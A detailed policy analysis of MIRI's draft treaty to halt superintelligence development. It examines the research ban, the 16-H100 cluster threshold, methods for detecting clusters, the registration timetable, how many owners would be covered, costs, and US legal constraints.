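### Why MIRI adds a ban on research

MIRI's draft therefore prohibits the research, whatever hardware it uses. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they aren't enthusiastic about it here. But they argue that AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computation, so it would keep improving under an agreement that limited only computation. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, until home computers became dangerous.

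Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances, because these might come with little warning. If the owner of 16 undeclared H100s found a method as valuable as the Transformer, the cluster could match the capability of a 10^24 FLOP run in about 100 days instead of two years. They think such discoveries are possible, since people learn from far less data than current models need. A completely different approach to AI might also require much less computation than today's methods, in which case neither the training limit nor the cluster threshold would offer much protection.

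The ban covers four subjects:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training a model across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the training limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the coalition's technical body would sort this research into "prohibited" and "controlled". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or host it on their chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

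This boundary will be hard to apply. FlashAttention makes training cheaper, but it also makes existing models cheaper to run, which the agreement allows. A chemist who improves a model for designing drugs may find a training method that works just as well for language models. For such cases, the draft requires governments to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but a researcher would still need to recognise the discovery as forbidden and be willing to give it up.

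The draft relies more on monitoring people than machines to enforce the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The estimate of frontier staff is suited to research that requires a large company, but a much larger group could have obtained the hardware used for the Transformer.

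Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside the government. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. They also mention the Asilomar conference of 1975, after which biologists accepted voluntary limits on experiments with recombinant DNA. Neither is a close match, because the methods that the banned AI research would build on are already in textbooks and public code. The difficulty of obtaining uranium and plutonium also reinforced the nuclear restrictions, whereas an AI researcher can begin with a gaming computer.

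A research ban and a cluster threshold can still make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Someone who uses a small cluster to break the ban eventually needs more chips to exploit the discovery. MIRI expects inspectors at declared facilities to flag any algorithm newer than the agreement in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s would itself be a violation. The threshold therefore limits how useful a secret discovery can be, though 16 chips would be enough if the discovery were large enough.

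The arrangement is weakest against a few people working quietly with ordinary hardware. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips, but concede that a small one might escape notice. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would do little to prevent that. If the research ban works, the choice between 16 and 100 chips mainly affects how fast someone could train a forbidden model. If the ban fails, a threshold of 16 would slow research that needs more compute but leave much of the work that needs less untouched.

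## Whether clusters that small can be found

A threshold of 16 H100s restrains owners who comply willingly or expect to be caught if they don't. In its post on the training limits, MIRI wrote that a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft agreement still uses the threshold because Scher and colleagues expect owners' reports, sales records, inspections and whistleblowers to reveal clusters that satellites cannot detect.

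### Power and heat

An H100 draws 700 watts, so 16 of them draw about 11 kW, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The rest of the server adds to this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW per chip, so 16 chips would need about 21 kW. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and the transmission lines that supply it are visible even in public satellite images.

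Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually the clearest sign of a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how cooling equipment changes with the number of chips. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and needs rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so rows of towers beside a small building stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 needs only packaged air conditioners,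 which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 MW, although smelters and paper mills have similar loads. One hundred H100s need about 100 kW, which is typical of a mid-sized business, and the United States has millions of such businesses.

### The tools at each size

An appendix to MIRI's draft rates eleven tools, first for a government searching its own territory and then for foreign verifiers checking that government's work. The ratings cover clusters of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 16 H100s, and "all sizes" in the table means these five sizes. The appendix also includes single chips, but no tool has a rating for them, and the plan is never to register them.

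| Tool | For a government at home | For foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports from owners | Very useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful from 1,000 up, somewhat at 100 and 16 | Very useful at all sizes |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100 up, somewhat at 16 | Very useful from 100 up, somewhat at 16 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Very useful from 100 up, somewhat at 16 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
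| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful from 10,000 up, somewhat at 1,000, no rating below | Very useful from 10,000 up, somewhat at 1,000, no rating below |
| Electricity data | Somewhat useful from 10,000 up, no rating below | Very useful from 10,000 up, no rating below |
| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | Very useful at 100 and 16, somewhat at 1,000, no rating above | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
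| Watching the black market | Very useful at 100 and 16, somewhat at 1,000, no rating above | Very useful from 16 to 10,000, no rating at 100,000 |
| Sting operations | Very useful at 100 and 16, no rating above | No rating |
| Tracking chips through firmware | Somewhat useful at 100 and 16, no rating above | Somewhat useful at 100 and 16, no rating above |
| Whistleblower programmes | Somewhat useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |

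Within its own borders, a government can look for the buildings that house clusters of more than 10,000 chips. To find clusters of 16 chips, it depends on owners coming forward, police work against smugglers, and sales records that may be incomplete.

Foreign verifiers have a harder task at the bottom of the range. Satellites don't need the observed country's cooperation, but they stop being useful below 1,000 chips. Spies and informers can also work without that government's consent, though the appendix rates human intelligence as only somewhat useful to foreigners at any cluster size. Of the four tools that Scher and colleagues consider very useful to foreigners at 16 chips, two depend heavily on other people's honesty. A foreign verifier receives owners' reports through the government that might be cheating. Sales records are better evidence, since even a secret government project probably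 bought its chips through a traceable supplier. But the most important records belong to Nvidia, so the United States could use them to check Chinese purchases more easily than China could check American ones.

The rating for whistleblowers also seems too high for clusters this small. Scher and colleagues argue that even a tightly compartmentalised state project involves many people, any of whom might talk. A large data centre does need many people, but one or two can run 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

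### The registration timetable and Article V

The same appendix sets deadlines for finding and registering clusters, counted from the day the agreement enters into force. The last column below shows how long clusters in each group would take to complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP, under MIRI's usual assumptions.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Deadline | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 1.2 days |
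| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

The plan starts with the largest clusters because they can reach the training limits soonest and are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that authorities would register most chips within days, because a few sites hold most of the hardware, but that most clusters would take much longer. This pace depends on governments already tracking every site above 1,000 chips before the agreement begins.

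Each deadline roughly matches the time the smallest clusters in its group would need to finish a banned run, but the largest clusters could finish well before it. An unreported cluster of 99 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, yet officials have two years under the timetable to find it, long enough for six such runs.

The timetable also conflicts with the agreement's main text. Article V gives each government 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster and to submit a full register. Under the appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would continue for about 20 months after that deadline, so a government that followed the appendix exactly could be in breach of Article V.

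The two texts are partly compatible. Owners must start reporting on day 1, and authorities should have all the reports by day 100. A government could then submit a register of every reported cluster on time and spend the next 20 months looking for owners who had not reported. But Article V makes no exception for clusters that owners fail to report. The drafters could fix this by limiting the 120-day duty to reported clusters, setting a separate two-year duty to search, and letting governments add clusters they find later to the updates they must already submit every 90 days.

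### Independent evidence on detection

Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that detection works down to about 10,000 H100s depends heavily on a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis of public material, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, so the top of MIRI's table seems somewhat optimistic too.

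The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that has long used satellite images to study nuclear sites, is more cautious about size. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 H100s, and warns that smaller ones may lack clear visual signs. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found discrepancies between company announcements and the images. Satellite images would therefore give a foreign government a real check on what owners of large sites declare.

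Epoch AI's public database gives some idea of how much outsiders can learn, mainly from public sources. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 large American data centres with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. However, the researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or other databases, then study it with satellite images. They concentrate on the largest sites and say they may be missing many below 100 MW. This method usually relies on the publicity that large projects attract, so it is little help in finding a small cluster that nobody has written about.

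Remote observation also gives only a rough estimate of how many chips a site holds. Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power partly from its cooling equipment, and says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site with 100,000 chips, an error of that size would be tens of thousands of chips. Satellites can confirm that a large declared site exists, but inspectors would have to go inside to count its chips.

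Sales data can help find smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, but officials would know whom to ask.

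*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Suppliers of specialised data-centre parts can report who their customers are, and inspectors can visit suspicious sites identified through images and news reports. Inspectors can also compare a building with its design plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. These methods suit purpose-built data centres but would reveal much less about two servers in a university laboratory.

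The independent work therefore broadly supports MIRI's view of clusters above 10,000 chips and its doubts about finding clusters of 16. The disagreement is mainly about clusters of around 1,000 chips, all of which MIRI wants governments to find within ten days. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection is already much harder at that size. By their figures, the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW, the power that 1,000 H100s need. Nobody could inspect that many in ten days, so meeting the deadline depends on owners' reports and sales records being nearly complete.

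### What an unreliable search is worth

Scher and colleagues argue that searching is still worthwhile because domestic authorities can cross-check documents. If a distributor's records show that a company bought 64 H100s and the company has declared 40, an official can ask to see the other 24. The official can also compare Nvidia's sales records with those of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. International inspectors could check samples of this data.

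The method works less well once chips have changed hands several times. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The official record for those chips ends with a buyer who no longer has them.

Even a search that misses most clusters in any given month can make a violation risky, because a banned run on so few chips takes so long. Suppose, for illustration, that the authorities have a 5% chance each month of discovering any given undeclared cluster of 16 H100s. Over the two years it needs to reach 10^24 FLOP, they would have about a 71% chance of finding it. If the work were instead divided among 25 such clusters for one month, the chance of finding at least one would be almost the same, provided the discoveries are independent.

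By the same arithmetic, a cluster of 100 H100s would finish in just under four months, with only an 18% chance of being discovered at 5% a month. To match the 71% chance for a 16-chip cluster, officials would need about a 27% chance of finding it each month. A threshold of 100 therefore protects this training limit as well as a threshold of 16 only if the larger clusters are more than five times as easy to find. Nobody has measured these probabilities. They also matter only where the authorities are seriously looking, which excludes cases where the government runs the secret cluster itself.

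### Whether to forbid what nobody can check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, suggests that countries may be much more willing to agree on rules they can reliably verify. They would want to detect a violation before the violator gained a meaningful advantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also says that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can check each other's compliance. A drafter who accepts this would set the threshold at a cluster size where detection works, perhaps 10,000 chips, and leave smaller clusters to national law.

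The usual precedent is the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required inspectors on the ground. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not from seismology, and both governments knew that inspectors could also spy. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed.

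A low cluster threshold would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Inspectors could in time visit all of them. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and a cluster of 16 chips doesn't need a data centre. Foreign inspectors would have to look for such clusters in universities, companies and military laboratories. Daley warns that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, which gives governments a reason to refuse it.

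The comparison fails because the two gaps carry different risks. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades, and neither saw a single underground test by the other as a mortal threat. MIRI thinks a single successful attempt to build superintelligence would be a mortal threat, so it has much less reason to accept such a gap.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a precedent for a ban that nobody can check. It prohibits an entire class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. The ban still gave other countries a clear rule to enforce at home, and few governments now defend such weapons in public. But it did not protect the United States against Soviet cheating, and a threshold of 16 chips would give China and the United States little protection against cheating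 by each other.

The agreement could set two standards. Each government would guarantee that it had declared every cluster above a size the others can detect, and would promise only reasonable efforts to find smaller ones. MIRI's draft already uses the weaker standard for loose chips. Under this arrangement, if 20 undeclared H100s were found in an American laboratory, that would be a matter for the American police and would not put the United States in breach of the treaty. A government could abuse the weaker standard by searching half-heartedly, but the present draft can't prevent that either.

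### Registries and controls on individual chips

Another approach is to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody has to search for clusters. A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. An inspector could ask the owner to produce the chip, and a missing chip would be evidence of a violation whatever the size of the cluster it had been moved to. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some registry of chip locations.

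They find that a chip registry loses much less of its effectiveness than detection does as the threshold falls, because it tracks each chip separately. A registry is practical because few companies make the essential parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, for example. A lower threshold would still make theft more worthwhile, since a thief would need fewer chips. But if every new chip entered the registry, governments would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

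Existing chips are the main weakness of a registry. Officials would have to reconstruct the history of some 20 million chips, including smuggled ones, from old sales records. MIRI's draft tracks new chips but doesn't require owners to register small numbers of existing ones. A drafter who wanted to enforce a threshold of 16 would have a strong reason to add that requirement, since officials who don't know who owns chips can't easily tell whether someone has assembled 17 of them.

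Controls built into the chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors' work. Under MIRI's timetable, owners would have to accept location tracking on their chips from day 1 to receive further performance or security updates. Since owners could go without the updates, Scher and colleagues treat this tracking as a supplement, useful mainly against private owners. They cite estimates that workable but less secure controls could be ready in months, while chips with strong built-in controls might take about four years.

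Other technical work concerns sites that inspectors already know about. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that rival states could quickly fit to existing data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort and new verification hardware. Both approaches could make it easier for owners of declared chips to keep using them, but would not help anyone find an undeclared cluster. Retrofitting older chips with strong controls has the same limitation. Scher and colleagues think engineers could do it in one to two years, but only if the authorities were already tracking the chips.

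## Who would be covered and what it would cost them

There seems to be no public count of clusters with 16 to 1,000 AI chips. Their owners rarely announce them and satellites can't identify them, so estimates of how many owners a low threshold would affect have to extrapolate from much larger systems.

### How many clusters each threshold would cover

Scher and colleagues extrapolate with a Pareto distribution, which describes groups with a few very large members and many small ones. They fitted it to a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which draws on public sources such as company announcements.

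The dataset is a poor guide to small clusters because it includes only systems that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they began operating. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to qualify. Pilz and colleagues also estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

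In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters with more than x chips is roughly proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 1, lowering the threshold tenfold covers ten times as many clusters. If α is 0.6, it covers about four times as many. The table shows how many clusters the world would have above each threshold for three illustrative guesses at α. It assumes 20 million H100s' worth of chips, roughly the number of leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts, all in clusters of 16 to 1 million H100-equivalents.

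| Threshold (H100s) | Clusters if α = 0.6 | Clusters if α = 0.8 | Clusters if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 30 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 220 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 840 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 3,400 | 8,900 | 18,000 |
| 16 | 10,000 | 39,000 | 113,000 |

The three guesses are nearly the same at a threshold of 10,000 chips but differ elevenfold at 16. Drafters therefore know roughly how many sites they would regulate with a high threshold, but not with a threshold of 16. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by asking owners for a single confidential report before choosing a threshold.

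Under all three guesses, more than 90% of the clusters above 16 H100s have fewer than 1,000 chips. Together these smaller clusters hold between 5% and 37% of the world's chips. Most owners affected by a threshold of 16 would therefore have a small share of the hardware.

The number of owners could be higher or lower than the number of clusters, because a large company may own dozens of clusters, while several research groups that share a building may jointly own one. The count would rise as laboratories replaced old machines, because a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips exceeds the limit.

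It is unclear who most of these owners are. Companies held about 80% of the computing power in the dataset in 2025, and governments and universities less than 20%, but those shares are for the largest systems. Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 100 or more to extend to AI start-ups and research organisations. There seem to be no comparable figures for hospitals, start-ups or university departments. As a pure guess, if 2,000 universities and research institutes had two covered clusters each, they would account for 40% of the lowest estimate in the table and less than 4% of the highest.

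### A laboratory with three servers

Suppose a university laboratory owns three eight-chip H100 servers. At MIRI's 2025 price, the 24 chips cost about $750,000. They form a covered cluster because they share a building.

When the agreement took effect, the laboratory would have to report the chips to a national authority, with their serial numbers, connections and other details for the government's register. Collecting this for three servers might take an afternoon, and the updates every 90 days would mostly confirm that nothing had changed. The laboratory would find it hard to avoid reporting, since Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have easy access to academic purchase records.

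The laboratory must then move its servers, because MIRI's plan requires owners of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to relocate them to a secured facility. Sites with more than 10,000 can usually stay where they are, and the plan is unclear about sites between those sizes. The laboratory still owns its chips and uses them over a network. Little changes for researchers who send short programs and receive small results. But a group with 50 terabytes of microscope images would need more than four days to upload them at 1 Gbit/s, and a hospital might not be allowed to send its patients' records.

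Any later move requires 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body. As written, the rule seems to cover returning a faulty chip to the manufacturer. The laboratory can't throw away a dead chip or sell its parts without permission, and has to wait for officials to supervise the chip's destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price.

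Inspectors may install tamper-proof cameras at the facility and measure the servers' power use, heat and network traffic. The operator may have to declare what the chips are running, and the technical body may rerun some of the jobs to check. The technical body may also slow the connections between chips, so that they can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. This restriction would suit a company that operates a chatbot, but it could make the machines useless to a laboratory that trains small models, even though the agreement permits such training.

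For a training run above 10^22 FLOP, which 24 H100s can reach in about five days, the laboratory must also get written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors and submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. It may use only methods from an approved list. The technical body can make exceptions for fields such as medical technology, including a presumption of approval for certain runs.

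The financial cost might be moderate. The servers need about 31 kW, so at a guessed price of $200 per kilowatt per month, hosting them would cost about $75,000 a year. The university would save part of this on its own electricity and cooling. Delays could be more expensive. If the chips have a useful life of four years, every six months they sit idle wastes about $94,000 of the purchase price. Some idle time is likely under the draft, because owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

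The laboratory could avoid these requirements by selling one server before the agreement took effect, which would leave it with exactly 16 H100s. After that, the agreement would forbid breaking up a cluster to escape the rule.

### The cost of relocation

Relocating one laboratory's chips means hiring a van and finding space in a data centre. Under the table's assumptions, owners worldwide would have to move between 1 million and 7.5 million chips, the number in clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips. At 1.3 kW per chip, the receiving facilities would need between 1.3 and 9.7 GW of spare capacity. By comparison, Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025.

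Scher and colleagues acknowledge that centralising chips could take longer than finding them, because governments might have to build more data centre space. Yet Article V gives governments 120 days to do both. A government could meet the deadline by storing chips unplugged in a guarded warehouse, but their owners would then be unable to use them.

The alternative to relocating the chips is to send inspectors to them. Scher and colleagues compare their plan with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. Inspectors would have one to three times as many sites as the agency with a threshold of 1,000 H100s, and at least 14 times as many, possibly 160 times, with a threshold of 16. Relocation makes a threshold of 16 manageable for inspectors by shifting much of the cost to owners.

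### The American reporting rule

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 would have covered far fewer owners and required far less of them. Its threshold was about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. On the assumptions above, the world has between 16 and 40 clusters of that size, and some companies own more than one. A separate duty would have applied to developers of very large models. The law firm Paul Weiss noted in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* that the training threshold for this duty was above the level of all or virtually all models then in use.

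Companies would have notified the department by email every quarter. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the department would then have sent follow-up questions. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), each notice would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the threshold would have had to file seven more quarterly reports, over nearly two years, confirming that nothing had changed. The department promised to keep the information confidential.

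The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objected even to this. Its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) asked for annual or twice-yearly reports and further safeguards. MIRI's draft would impose a similar reporting schedule on a university department and also take away its machines.

Supporters often argue that computing thresholds spare small organisations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes this case for limits on training, arguing that training the most advanced models costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialised hardware. The argument works for a threshold of 100,000 chips but is much weaker for one of 16, which an owner can exceed with about $500,000 of equipment.

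### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how an international agreement can require thousands of ordinary businesses to make declarations. Many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons or everyday products, much as AI chips have dangerous and harmless uses. Companies declare their plants to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

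The convention sorts chemicals into groups and sets a different threshold for each. The table gives the annual quantities above which a plant must be declared. These figures come from two documents by India's national authority, NACWC: *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* and a summary of the rules for other chemical plants. The text of the convention on acts.co.za, a South African legal site, confirms the 30-tonne figure for Schedule 3.

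| Chemicals | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Schedule 2A*, which contains the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A chemicals | 100 kg |
| Schedule 2B, mainly ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3, chemicals with large industrial uses | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals in total | 200 tonnes |

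The Chemical Weapons Convention's highest declaration threshold is 200,000 times its lowest, because a kilogram of one chemical can matter more than a hundred tonnes of another. MIRI's draft sets a single threshold and imposes all the duties on every owner above it. The parties could instead require a simple report above 16 H100s, inspections above a few hundred, and continuous monitoring only above several thousand. Graduated rules would cost small owners much less, but inspectors would know less about how small clusters were used.

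Most plants declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention are in the least dangerous group. China declared 1,425 industrial facilities for 2014, according to its implementation report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. Of these, 1,211 were in its category for other organic chemicals. A chart by NACWC shows more than 500 plants of this kind in India. A low cluster threshold would probably produce a similar list, made up mostly of small sites of little interest to inspectors.

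Inspectors visit only a sample of the plants. DESNZ, the department that administers the convention in the UK, tells companies that most but not all declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection. OPCW (2018) counted 241 industrial inspections worldwide in 2017, which took 3,139 inspector-days, or about 13 each. At that rate, inspectors would need almost six years to visit every plant that China declared for 2014.

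Inspecting every cluster above 16 H100s once a year, for 13 days each, would take between 130,000 and 1.5 million inspector-days. Three servers are much simpler than a chemical plant, so a visit might need only one day. Even then, the inspections would take between 3 and 36 times as many inspector-days as the OPCW spent on industry inspections in 2017. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't try to monitor every plant continuously or require companies to move their equipment into shared buildings.

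Some governments struggle to file even annual declarations on time. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared facilities or activities for 2023, but only 68 of them had met the end-of-March deadline (OPCW 2025). MIRI's draft would require four register updates a year.

#### Trade secrets and private property

The convention limits what foreign inspectors can learn. Under managed access, a government can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers before a challenge inspection, as long as it makes reasonable efforts to answer the inspectors' concerns in other ways. The American law implementing the convention requires the owner's consent or a warrant to inspect private premises. It also lets owners sue the US government for compensation if inspectors take their property, including trade secrets.

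Governments share some information with other countries only as national totals. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) explains that Britain sets no minimum quantity for its national totals of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and that universities as well as companies supply data for its declarations. An agreement on AI chips could copy this arrangement. The laboratory with three servers would report them to its own government, which would tell the other parties only how many small clusters it had found and how many chips they contained. The other parties could not check an individual entry without asking for more information, but they would have less reason to collect the names and addresses of thousands of small owners.

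### Searches of private premises

Under MIRI's draft, a government must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours after the coalition's council calls for a challenge inspection. Until then, officials from another country may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft allows 20 such inspections a year in each country, by inspectors whom both governments have approved. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

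In the United States, these searches would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and can't be overridden by a treaty. Officials normally need a warrant to enter private premises without consent. Judges can issue one for a routine inspection without evidence of wrongdoing if the officials follow a neutral plan. A 24-hour deadline may leave enough time to get a warrant, but searching everyone who leaves a building would be harder to defend.

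An exception allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Scher and colleagues point to other industries in which the American government watches private businesses continuously. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. Those precedents would give more support to supervising large commercial data centres under licence than to entering a university office because it might contain 17 chips.

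The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2024 rule, lets the American government gather information about industry by demanding records, inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony. Those powers belong to the American government and serve the national defence, so Congress would probably need to pass a new law before Chinese inspectors could enter a private American building.

The two MIRI texts also differ over who would monitor the owner's data centres. The notes to the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website assign this to the owner's government and an international agency. The November draft refers only to "the relevant parties" and gives the United States and China a direct role. An American laboratory would probably object less to an American official accompanied by an international inspector than to a Chinese official.

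### Seizure and compensation

The draft allows owners to keep ownership of their chips, but the laboratory would lose physical possession of its servers. The Fifth Amendment's takings clause requires the American government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues accept this and suggest the clause as a legal route for consolidating chips. Governments could buy chips outright or offer owners benefits, such as subsidised electricity, to move them voluntarily.

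The government might owe owners compensation even if they keep title to their servers. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, even though the growers kept a share of any profit from its sale. An owner who can use a relocated server over a network keeps much more of its value than the growers kept of their raisins, so the compensation might be small. The courts would have to decide whether any is owed and how much.

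At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, buying all the chips in clusters of 16 to 1,000 would cost between $32 billion and $234 billion on the assumptions above. Used chips are worth less, and many owners would probably prefer to keep theirs. The wide range is another reason to count the clusters before choosing a threshold.

American courts might also interpret a low threshold narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under the chemical weapons law for spreading irritant chemicals on a former friend's door handle, car and mailbox. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover such a local crime. If Congress wanted an AI law to cover someone who linked 17 chips in a garage, it would need to say so clearly.

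### Information that rivals would receive

The register entry would give a foreign government the laboratory's address and a description of its equipment. Those details could be valuable if the registrant is a chip designer or a weapons laboratory. Reports on larger training runs would reveal much more, including code and data. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the main risks of governing AI through hardware.

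Under MIRI's draft, inspectors of a declared training run can't take data or storage devices off site, and the owner supervises and logs their access to data. Sensitive facilities may use more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. Scher and colleagues also cite the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

Another clause weakens these protections. The coalition's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered, so that each government can check compliance independently. Even if its own staff kept every secret, the body would have to pass an American company's confidential report to China. The drafters could exclude code, training data and the names of small owners while still sharing chip counts and inspection results for the independent check.

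Lighter monitoring of sensitive sites also creates a fairness problem. Military and intelligence agencies would be obvious candidates for lighter monitoring, and they are also the owners most able to run a secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal rules could damage the agreement if people saw them as unfair. A university that had to give up three servers might well object if a military laboratory kept its own under lighter supervision.

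### The civil-liberties objection

The same powers could help a government control its citizens. A register would show it which organisations had substantial computing power outside its control. Relocation would force a newspaper or human rights group with more than 16 H100s to use machines in a building monitored by officials. The draft also permits devices that would let the coalition's council switch off chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. To enforce its ban on certain AI research, the draft includes interviews with researchers and checks on where they work.

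Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that uncontrolled AI development carries a much greater risk of tyranny. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they propose giving officials narrowly defined powers, making the officials' work transparent and placing some decisions under international control.

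The main reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence to be built if there is no agreement. Others would be accepting new surveillance now to prevent a danger they think is unlikely or many decades away. Existing surveillance is also a weak argument for more, since critics of the new powers may object to the old ones too.
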